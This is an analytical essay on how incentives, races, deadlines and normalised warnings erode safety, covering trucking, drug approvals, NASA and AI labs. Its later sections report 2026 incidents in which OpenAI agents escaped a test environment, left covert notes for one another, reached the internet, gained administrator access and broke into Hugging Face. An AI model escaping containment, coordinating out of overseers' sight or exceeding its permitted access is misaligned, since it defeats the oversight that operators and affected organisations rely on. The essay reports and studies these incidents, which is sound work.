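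Paying truck drivers by the hour might reduce their incentive to hurry, but researchers could not compare it with piece rates because nearly every carrier uses them, according to Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers. Comparisons between well-paid and badly paid drivers are also misleading. The National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024) explains that experienced drivers with good safety records can command better pay and get better loads. Pay and safety would therefore go together even if pay had no effect on how anybody drove.

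One trucking company raised its drivers' pay by an average of 39.1% in February 1997. Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer (2006), in *Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety*, found that drivers who worked there both before and after the rise crashed less often afterwards, even allowing for the experience they had gained. The rise also persuaded more drivers to stay, but that reduced crashes only by keeping older, more experienced people. This is a single company, and something else may have changed there in 1997. *Truck driver relative pay and motor carrier safety performance* covers many more carriers and reports fewer crashes at those in places where drivers earned more relative to local households. Roads and traffic also differ between those places, so the company's pay rise is better evidence that higher pay reduces crashes.

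Both studies test the effect of how much drivers earn, not whether they are paid by the mile or by the hour. A driver with a higher rate per mile gains more from each extra mile, so under the multitask model he should be less careful. But he also reaches the income he needs sooner and has more to lose if he loses his job after a crash. Results from the pay rise suggest that these effects can outweigh the first. High pay at AI labs is therefore not a problem in itself, and whether a researcher can lose that pay by delaying a project may matter more.

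### Share options and product recalls

A share option lets a chief executive buy shares later at a price fixed now. She profits if the shares rise above that price, and if they fall, she leaves the option unused and loses nothing. Suppose the fixed price is $100. A cautious plan is certain to take the shares to $105, while a reckless plan has an even chance of taking them to $130 or $60. The reckless plan is worse for shareholders, whose shares would be worth $95 on average, but it makes each option worth $15 on average instead of $5.

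Boards often grant stock options because they think chief executives are too timid. *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) found that companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in options were more likely to recall products afterwards, and recalled them more often. According to Gilroy's summary for the University of Notre Dame (2015), the study covered 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration, using data from 2004 to 2011. The researchers measured pay over two years and recalls in the following year.

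That order rules out the recalls themselves having changed the pay. However, a board that wants new products quickly may both grant options and push for speed, in which case the options could reflect its ambitions rather than cause the recalls. Recalls, like recorded errors in hospitals, also depend partly on how hard people look for faults, though it is not obvious why companies that look harder would pay more in options. Adam Wowak, the lead author, said only that recalls could be an unintended consequence of option pay.

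The link was weaker for chief executives who had been in the job longer and almost absent for founders, perhaps because founders wanted to protect the companies they had built. Co-founders run both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the study gives less reason to worry about their pay than about a newly hired executive's. But a founder who wants to protect a company may also be very reluctant to let a rival overtake it.

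Restricted shares, which an executive receives after staying for some years or meeting a target, lose value when the share price falls. Boards have been replacing options with them, and Wowak thought they might encourage a more balanced view of risk, though his study did not test this. A limitation that matters more for AI is that shares give an executive a financial reason to prevent harm to strangers only if that harm eventually costs the company money.

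### Races between companies

Leaders who want their lab to go slowly may still fear that a rival will go faster. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

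A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then roughly *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is worthwhile when *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can deter it only by choosing a safety level of at most Δ/*e* (or 1, if Δ/*e* is higher). With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses at most 0.2 and the chance of disaster is at least 80%. If *e* falls to 0.4, the leader can choose a safety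 level of up to 0.5.

Adding teams makes the race closer. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the leader's average advantage is one-third with two teams and one-sixth with five. With complete enmity, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five. Knowing more about capabilities can also raise the risk. If two such teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50% rather than 67%, because neither can tell when a rival is close behind and cut its precautions in response.

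These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in 2019 that customers, courts and regulators can make unsafe AI expensive for the company that builds it. The race model leaves out this reason to take care. They also thought companies could cooperate if they trusted one another and shared some of the gains. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned a year earlier that talk of a race could help start one.

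The race model also has only one winner and one decision. Real labs release many AI models and repeatedly overtake one another, so they can learn from near misses and regain a lost lead. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 and stayed in the industry. That is some evidence against the strictest version of the race model, although a company may find it much easier to pause after a scandal than before one. Labs also lose less by waiting if they can regain the lead, but they may not believe they will get a second chance, which is one reason some people want shared limits.

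Evidence from other industries suggests that competition reduces care most when customers do not want it. Victor Bennett and colleagues (2013) found that vehicle-testing stations in New York State passed more cars on emissions tests when they had more competitors nearby. Drivers wanted their cars to pass, while the pollution affected other people. Airline passengers do want care, and American flying kept getting safer after Congress let airlines compete on fares in 1978. However, Nancy Rose (1990) found that less profitable airlines, especially small ones, tended to have more accidents.

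An AI lab's customers will complain if a coding assistant deletes their files, but they can't tell how safely the lab tested the model. That testing can also harm other companies, as OpenAI's did to Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Compute and status at OpenAI

Researchers at a frontier lab compete for computing power as well as money. They need computing power to run experiments, and without experiments they have few results to show when managers decide promotions, so access to it works as a reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom warned that people may neglect teamwork when their employer rewards individual projects and cannot tell who contributed what to the team. Similarly, a researcher who spends a week checking another group's grader may have little to show for it. Labs publish very little about how they decide promotions, so it is hard to say how often this happens.

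OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known case. In July 2023, OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over the following four years. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, and many others shortened this to 20% of OpenAI's computing resources, which is a much larger promise for a growing company. If OpenAI's computing power tripled in a year, a fifth of the old total would be less than 7% of the new one.

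When Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and "struggling for compute". He had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Sam Altman publicly replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. Later that month, Fortune cited unnamed people familiar with the team's work, reporting that OpenAI had never given the team its promised share of compute and had repeatedly turned down its requests.

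OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months and has not published figures showing whether it was on course to keep the promise. Nearly every research group wants more compute than it has, so a shortage alone does not show that OpenAI neglected safety. But a promise of a fixed share is meant to protect a team from competition for compute, and Leike's account suggests that this one did not. Salib, a law professor, concluded that OpenAI had probably stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. A less dramatic explanation is that managers short of chips kept choosing the projects whose benefits they could see soonest, as the multitask model would predict.

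Shares and options give staff a further stake in the company's growth, especially when they expect it to sell shares to the public. One employee among thousands can barely change the share price, so owning shares may only slightly affect how carefully she checks her code. It may have more effect on whether she supports a costly delay to the whole company's plans.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face intrusion. He alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. He called the intrusion the predictable result of an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*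 (2026). AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him as saying the intrusion was one of 80 known incidents.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Taking away those profits would directly reduce the company's incentive to move fast.

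OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. Bonta's office says the company has not answered its detailed questions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, in the week of the lawsuit, OpenAI also announced agreements giving four outside evaluators access to its internal models and systems.

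No court has yet tested these allegations, and the intrusion alone cannot prove the claim about culture. Anthropic's models also broke into real organisations during tests, which supports Pusateri's point that the problem is not unique to OpenAI. But this does not show that speed was harmless, since a race would push every lab to take the same shortcuts. The figure of 80 incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the incidents were or how many tests OpenAI ran.

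Bonta has also accused OpenAI of disregarding red flags, according to Reuters (*California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*). The alert of 27 June, the best-documented warning, only partly fits that description, because on-call staff investigated it before deciding to let the evaluation continue. They may have misjudged what they saw, or they may have known that stopping the test would be unpopular. Internal messages from that day and records of what happened to staff who had stopped earlier tests would be better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than the break-in itself.

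## How funding cycles and deadlines affect quality

Staff may also let a test continue because the schedule leaves no room for a delay. This pressure often starts with money. A department may have to spend its budget before the year ends, a team may have to finish a product by a date its managers promised investors, or a company may be running out of cash. Each of these can lower quality in a different way.

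### A simple model of testing

Suppose a new system contains 100 defects, and testers find the remaining defects at a continuous rate of 30% per week. After *t* weeks, 100e^(−0.3*t*) are left, which is about 9 after eight weeks and about 41 after three.

Testers find 26 defects in the first week and only 3 in the eighth, although both weeks cost the same. A manager who needs to save time will therefore find the last weeks easiest to cut.

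Testing also comes last, so delays in earlier work leave less time for it. In a hypothetical plan with 16 weeks for building, 8 for testing and a fixed launch date, if building took 21 weeks, testers would have three weeks left, and customers would receive more than four times as many defects as planned.

In this model, each kind of financial pressure affects a different variable. A rush to spend money may lead teams to start more bad projects, a deadline shortens testing, and a shortage of money leaves fewer people to test. The figures are only illustrative.

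| Situation | Defects at the start | Rate of finding them, per week | Weeks of testing | Defects left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work goes to plan | 100 | 30% | 8 | 9 |
| Hasty spending buys a worse system | 200 | 30% | 8 | 18 |
| A deadline cuts testing short | 100 | 30% | 3 | 41 |
| A shortage halves the testing effort | 100 | 15% | 8 | 30 |

Hiring more testers can only partly make up for lost time. To get down to 9 defects in three weeks, the team would have to find them at a rate of 80% a week, nearly three times as fast. New testers need time to learn the system, and some faults appear only after it has run for weeks.

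Real defects also differ in how hard they are to find. Suppose 80 of the 100 are easy, with a rate of 50% a week, and 20 are hard, with a rate of 10%. After three weeks of testing, about 18 easy defects and 15 hard ones remain, and after eight weeks, about 1 and 9. The extra five weeks remove nearly all the remaining easy defects but only about six hard ones, so a different kind of test may help more with the hard defects than a longer one.

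### Money that expires

Most US federal agencies lose any money they have not committed by the end of the financial year on 30 September. Officials may also fear that Congress will give them less next year if they leave some unspent. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) found that agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the year as in an average week before it. That last week made up nearly 9% of the year's contract spending, compared with about 2% if they had spread it evenly.

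A surge in spending near the end of the year can be sensible, because officials may have kept money back for emergencies and then spent it on useful things. The quality of what agencies buy is therefore better evidence of waste than the amount they spend. Liebman and Mahoney found that large information technology projects from the end of the year received substantially lower official ratings. Agencies may leave their less promising projects until last, or write worse contracts in a hurry. Either explanation would fit the idea that the expiry date leads agencies to buy things they would otherwise have rejected or planned better.

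The Department of Justice has special permission to carry over unused money and spend it on information technology in later years. Liebman and Mahoney found only a small year-end rise in its technology spending. The one large project it started in the last week of a year had a good rating, but a single project is very weak evidence about quality. There is better evidence that agencies rush less when they can keep unspent money, so a government can reduce the rush without cutting budgets.

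### Drug approvals just before a deadline

For two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing new drugs. Congress then let it collect fees from drug companies in return for faster decisions. The agency had six months to review priority drugs, such as those for conditions with no satisfactory treatment, and twelve months (ten after 1997) to review others. It had to meet these deadlines for nine drugs in ten or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. Once a drug had missed its deadline, it no longer counted towards the target, so the agency had less reason to hurry its review.

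Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, examined the timing of 1,034 FDA drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance had fallen by a factor of nearly twelve. Before the deadlines existed, approvals had been unusually rare in the sixth month. When the deadline for other drugs moved from twelve months to ten, approvals in the tenth month also became much more likely. This is strong evidence that deadlines changed when the FDA made its decisions.

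Researchers disagree about whether the decisions also became worse. In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that 14% of drugs approved just before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of others. They counted drugs that left the market for safety reasons or gained a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. FDA officials could not reproduce the figures, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton pointed out that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before their deadlines.

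Carpenter admitted that he and his colleagues had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said that many were missing from the FDA's own records too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports his corrected figures, which show problems with 15% of the 88 drugs approved close to a deadline and 5% of the 226 others. Only 28% of the drugs in this comparison were approved close to a deadline, which seems inconsistent with Throckmorton's "vast majority", so the two sides were probably classifying approvals differently.

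The percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a dispute over a few warnings can matter a good deal. If four of the problems in the first group turned out to be mistakes, and researchers found four more in the second, the gap would shrink to 10% against 7%.

In 2012, Carpenter and colleagues analysed 337 drugs, controlling for the disease, the novelty of the treatment and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high, and the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected both problems, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli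 was an FDA economist and had some interest in defending the agency, but Carpenter also had an earlier finding to defend. It is plausible that the deadlines harmed safety, but this is much less certain than the rush of approvals before them.

If the deadlines did cause harm, Carpenter and colleagues suspect it happened near the end of the review, when officials had too little time to discuss a drug's risks and how to explain them. The FDA might then correctly approve a drug but warn doctors too little about its risks. An AI lab in a similar hurry might finish measuring what a model can do but leave too little time to design safeguards based on the results.

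Deadlines also have benefits. The average FDA drug review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. If a drug saves 1,000 lives a year, approving it 14 months sooner saves nearly 1,200. A deadline can therefore be worthwhile even if it causes some errors, a possibility Carpenter and colleagues accept.

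### Companies that just meet their forecasts

An earnings forecast can work much like a deadline for a public company. Analysts predict how much the company will earn, and its share price may fall sharply if it earns less. eBay's shares lost 22% when it missed a forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

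Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared American companies that met or just beat analysts' earnings forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. About one worker in 24 was injured in the first group and one in 27 in the second, according to OHS Insider, which makes the first group's rate about 12% higher. After adjusting for other differences between companies, Caskey and Ozel still found injury rates 5–15% higher in the first group.

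Injuries were more common at companies that came close to their forecasts, where a small saving or a little more output could have decided whether they met them, than at companies that missed them or comfortably beat them. This pattern is hard to explain by successful companies being busier, which should have raised injuries at those that comfortably beat their forecasts, or by companies struggling, which should have raised injuries at those that missed. Injuries at the companies close to their forecasts also coincided with higher output per worker and with cuts in optional spending, which can include training and supervision.

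The link was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries cost employers more, and in companies with many government contracts, since governments often avoid suppliers with poor safety records. Caskey and Ozel suggest that managers find it harder to overlook injuries when the costs are obvious. These findings are statistical associations, and companies near a forecast may differ in ways the researchers could not measure.

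Attention from analysts may also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) reports lower injury rates at companies followed by more analysts, especially where internal oversight was weak. Their managers also discussed safety more often when presenting results. Close scrutiny of a whole company may make managers more careful, even if being just short of a single target makes them less careful.

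### When money runs short

Airlines can save money by doing less maintenance, training crews less thoroughly or keeping older aircraft. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found a link between low profits and accidents. Rose compared each year's accidents with the previous year's profits because a crash can itself reduce profits in the year it happens.

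Peter Madsen's study covered 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to Brigham Young University, where he worked, the risk of an accident was highest when an airline was very close to its financial target, which he based on its recent performance. The risk fell by 7% for every 10% that results departed from the target, in either direction. This suggests that an airline doing very badly may be safer than one that has nearly reached its target, whereas Rose's results suggest the opposite.

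The two studies cover different airlines and mostly different years, and Rose looked for a steady rise or fall rather than a peak in the middle. Madsen's peak resembles the one Caskey and Ozel found around earnings forecasts. Madsen found the same pattern when he replaced accidents with 5,829 less serious incidents. However, Rose warned that careful airlines may report more of their incidents, as Edmondson's better-led hospital units seemed to do with drug errors. This confirmation is therefore weaker than one might expect from so many incidents.

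Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw (2016) studied companies in many industries and found that those with more debt had higher injury rates. Injury rates also rose after a company unexpectedly lost cash and fell after it unexpectedly gained cash. These unexpected changes are better evidence than the comparison by debt, because badly run companies may have both more debt and more injuries. The results suggest that some companies know how to make work safer but delay spending on it when money is tight.

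A safety team can be short of staff or computing power even at a leading AI lab that has raised a lot of money, as OpenAI's Superalignment team said it was.

### Columbia and the February 2004 date

NASA was working to a fixed deadline with a shrinking budget when it lost the space shuttle Columbia. The shuttle broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing all seven people on board. During the launch sixteen days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing.

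At the time, NASA was trying to meet a launch date of 19 February 2004 for Node 2, a connecting section that would complete the core of the American part of the International Space Station. The project was billions of dollars over budget, and the White House was treating the date as a test of whether NASA could manage it. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to the launch.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that NASA's shuttle launch schedule had no room for unforeseen problems. Meeting it would have required four launches in five months, an effort comparable to the one just before the loss of Challenger in 1986. Staff were already neglecting some requirements for recertifying flight controllers. The shuttle programme had also lost about 40% of its purchasing power over roughly a decade, so it had little spare capacity for the extra work.

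Foam from the same part of the tank had hit another shuttle's booster in October 2002. Managers asked for an analysis but let two more shuttles fly before it was due, the second of which was Columbia.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers wanted pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, and NASA staff made three attempts to get them. The manager in charge of the mission team stopped the request after she could not find anyone with a formal requirement for the pictures, but she had not asked the engineers analysing the damage. The board later concluded that managers had worried more about the foam's effect on the schedule than about the possible danger to Columbia. The board thought another shuttle might have been able to rescue the crew, though at considerable risk, if NASA had discovered the hole early in the flight.

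The February date was probably only part of the explanation. Foam had often hit shuttles without causing a disaster, and many managers sincerely believed it could not cause one. They might have refused the pictures even without a deadline. However, the deadline gave them a reason to prefer the conclusion that the foam strike was not dangerous, and it left less time to check whether this was true.

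Richard Feynman, a physicist who helped investigate the Challenger accident, warned that NASA had "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments", changed its safety criteria to keep flights on schedule. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer on the OECD's AI website, applies his warning to developers who train larger models before working out how to assess the risks. The essay also attributes the US Navy's failure to certify the submarine USS Scorpion under its SUBSAFE programme before it sank in 1968 to schedule pressure. Nobody has established why the submarine sank, so the loss is weak evidence that the missing certification was fatal.

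### Dates that matter to AI labs

Investors sometimes set deadlines as a condition of funding. In March 2025, the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but the total could have fallen to $20 billion if OpenAI had not changed its corporate structure by the end of the year. Meeting that condition was a job for lawyers and directors, not engineers. A condition tied to a model's release or to sales targets would put more pressure on testing, but labs rarely publish the terms of their funding.

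Selling shares to the public creates further deadlines. Anthropic filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026, and OpenAI said it had filed its own papers about a week later, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. By September, both were tentatively planning to sell shares as early as the end of the year. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the month after the filings, but the timing alone does not show that the two were connected. Anthropic's models had broken into a real organisation's systems in January, five months before the company filed.

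A planned offering can also encourage caution, because a serious accident just before the sale could be extremely expensive. Some sceptics told the newspaper that both labs had financial reasons to delay their offerings, whatever they said about safety. After an offering, a lab would face regular earnings forecasts like those Caskey and Ozel studied, and closer attention from analysts. Evidence from other industries suggests that the forecasts could make the lab less careful, while the analysts' attention could make it more careful.

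Reserved computing power is like a budget that expires every hour. A lab may reserve a large group of chips months before a training run, and it pays for them whether or not the run is ready. If a lab rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, they cost $4.8 million a day, so leaving them idle for two weeks while engineers check the graders would waste about $67 million. Waiting usually costs less than this because the lab can use the chips for other work. Keeping that work checked and ready to run can make a delay much cheaper, which gives the lab less reason to hurry, just as the Department of Justice has less reason to hurry because it can carry money over.

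Rivals also create deadlines, often without meaning to. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI began trying to solve a famous unsolved mathematical problem in 2026 after seeing rumours that Anthropic had already solved one. Starting an experiment because of a rumour is fairly harmless, but releasing a model because of one may not be. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Those conditions could prevent a hasty response if someone has time to apply them.

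### When labs shortened their safety tests

One of the earliest known cases occurred at Google as it hurried to compete with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible-innovation group, had overruled members of her team who thought the company's chatbot, Bard, was not ready. Gennai replied that she had added to the list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental release. By her account, the review worked as intended. The disagreement is mainly over whether the reviewers' advice still influenced the decision once Google's leaders wanted a product.

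OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in 2024 is a clearer example of a deadline reducing the time for testing. The Washington Post reported that the company compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week before the launch that May, and that staff received invitations to the launch party before the tests were complete. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

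In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. One GPT-4 tester said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. Under the simple testing model, if testers need eight weeks on average to discover a capability, they have about a 12% chance of finding it in one week.

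OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could justify a shorter testing period, because software can run thousands of trials overnight. But it helps much less with hazards that nobody has thought to test for, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison of how many problems the old and new methods found.

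These accounts rely heavily on anonymous staff, and people who feel rushed are probably more likely to talk to journalists. They also give the length of the tests but not the number of errors the testers missed. None shows that a longer test would have prevented a particular accident.

Labs do not always keep to planned dates. OpenAI shelved the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A lab could make such decisions easier by announcing no date until the testers have the final model, and by promising them a minimum number of weeks from then. In the example of the 16-week build, 9 defects would then remain even if building took five weeks too long. The overrun would only delay the launch, which managers would notice immediately, rather than add 32 defects that they might never hear about.

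No study has yet measured how funding dates affect errors in AI labs. Comparing finished models would be difficult because so few exist. Researchers would need roughly 140 models released just before important dates, and another 140 released at other times, to have a good chance of detecting a difference like the one in Carpenter's corrected figures (15% against 5%). Labs also tend to change their methods between models, so the effect of the dates would be hard to separate from the effect of those changes.

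A lab could learn more from its training environments, which are much more numerous. It could record when engineers finished each environment, then check whether those finished in the last two weeks before a training run were more likely to have confirmed faults than earlier ones. Reviewers should not know which environments were finished late, because they may search those harder. If faults were more common in the late environments, the lab would still have to check whether engineers had left the most difficult ones until last.

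## How organisations come to accept warning signs

A deadline can push people into accepting a risk once, but some organisations accept the same risk repeatedly, until the people involved no longer think of it as unusual. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to accept departures from its own standards because nothing bad has yet followed. She developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

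### Damaged seals on the space shuttle

The space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in sections, and a pair of rubber rings at each joint kept hot gas from escaping. The design allowed for no damage to the rings. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them. They blamed holes in the putty that shielded the ring and changed how they applied the putty. The next few flights came back without the same damage.

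Erosion of the space shuttle's booster O-rings returned on the tenth flight, in February 1984. Engineers calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring before the flow stopped. Because rings with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in tests, the engineers judged the damage an acceptable risk. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, they found soot that had got past the main rings. On a flight that April, gas burned through a main ring in another joint and began to erode the backup. NASA then placed a formal constraint on launches, but its booster manager waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

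Before the Challenger disaster, engineers compared each new case of O-ring damage with what they had already accepted, and it seemed only a little worse. Richard Feynman objected that their margin of safety was meaningless because the rings were not supposed to erode at all. The successful flights were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, since by the reasoning behind the rule of three, 24 flights without a disaster are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%.

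Vaughan thought the warnings before the Challenger accident were hard to interpret at the time. Some were mixed, because flights without O-ring damage followed flights with it. Others were weak, such as the engineers' suspicion that cold stiffened the rubber O-rings, which they could not yet prove. By 1985 damage was so common that it had become routine.

On the evening before Challenger's launch, temperatures were expected to be around freezing, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C). NASA's managers questioned their evidence, partly because the joints between booster sections had also been damaged on one of the warmer flights. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The discussion had focused on flights with joint damage and left out those without it. Here is the record of joint damage for all 23 earlier flights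 whose boosters NASA had recovered.

| Temperature of the joint | Flights with damaged seals | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F (18°C) | 4 | 0 |
| Above 65°F (18°C) | 3 | 16 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 250. This slightly overstates the evidence, because anyone choosing 65°F as the cutoff now has already seen the data. Even so, the engineers had the figures they needed but had not put them together.

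### Why Vaughan rejected the story of reckless managers

The waivers that NASA's managers granted before the Challenger launch followed a standard procedure, with its own paperwork and reviews. Before Vaughan learned this, she had seen the waivers as evidence that managers set aside inconvenient rules. She had suspected what many people concluded, that the managers broke safety rules and risked seven lives to keep to the schedule. But the same managers had delayed other launches over technical problems, and engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had earlier agreed that the eroded seals were safe to fly.

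Normalisation was only one part of Vaughan's explanation of the Challenger disaster. Congress and NASA's leaders had promised frequent, affordable flights, so staff took schedule pressure for granted. Information also got lost as it moved up the hierarchy, because senior officials saw short summaries of long technical arguments. Vaughan called this structural secrecy, although nobody had to be hiding anything. The officials with the final say over Challenger did not know about the previous evening's argument over whether to launch.

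Vaughan's account explains the years of accepted erosion better than it explains the evening before the launch, when engineers did object. She argues that NASA's managers were applying their usual standard, which required numbers rather than a suspicion about the effect of cold on rubber. But the burden of proof can be misplaced even when people follow every procedure. Managers normally expected engineers to show that a flight was safe, and that evening the engineers felt they had to prove it was unsafe.

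### Rasmussen's unseen boundary

Vaughan explained how people come to accept a risk, but not why practice tends to move towards danger. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen offered a general answer in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's everyday work as a point moving inside three boundaries. If the point crosses the first, the organisation runs out of money; if it crosses the second, staff have more work than they can do; and if it crosses the third, there is an accident.

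Managers cut costs to keep work away from the financial boundary, and staff find easier ways to do things to keep it away from overload. Both tend to move the work towards the accident boundary. People usually notice at once when they are short of money or exhausted, but they may not discover where that boundary is until they cross it.

Extra safeguards can make that boundary even harder to see. Suppose ten dangerous errors occur each year, and four independent checks each catch 90% of them. An error would get past all four about once in 1,000 years. If staff abandon one check to save time, that becomes once in 100 years, and if they abandon a second, once in ten. The organisation still has a 90% chance of getting through the next year without an accident, so its staff may reasonably think the abandoned checks were a waste of time. Rasmussen also pointed out that several groups can each drop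 a different check without knowing about the others.

He doubted that campaigns for more careful work would last, because the pressures for cheaper and easier work never stop. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise recovering when they get close to it. His model is more useful for illustration than for prediction, since nobody can measure in advance how far an organisation is from its next accident. Some shortcuts are real improvements, and these can look the same as dangerous ones to people inside the organisation.

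### What OpenAI's staff knew, and when

Both ideas apply to the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment through flaws in an internal software service. OpenAI has published a technical report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research studied more than a thousand records of what the agents did. Under the two groups' agreement with OpenAI, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation or the earlier incidents in training, so the account of what staff knew and decided comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

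On 8 May, during training, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent tried to get round the restriction and failed. Within a week, agents were leaving notes for one another in the software service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. OpenAI says an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access around then. OpenAI does not name the team or say whom the team told.

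The Next Web wrote that OpenAI "knew in late May", but possibly only one team knew. An organisation preoccupied with failure, the first of the five HRO principles, would have treated the discovery as a near miss, because the isolation had failed without hurting anyone and there was time to find out why. But training continued while agents could still reach the internet. The internal research model that later did most of the damage at Hugging Face trained during those weeks.

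On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert because agents were scanning OpenAI's network. On-call staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. They saw that the agents were using a software service as a message board, but let the test continue. The agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before, though OpenAI does not say whether the staff knew this.

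The staff may have reasoned that agents are expected to hack in a hacking test. If they had been reluctant to simplify, they would have asked why agents that were supposed to work alone were working together. If they had deferred to expertise, they would have consulted someone who studied the models' behaviour as well as someone who knew the network. OpenAI could also have stopped the test relatively safely and run it later, much as a pilot landing on a carrier can be told to fly round again.

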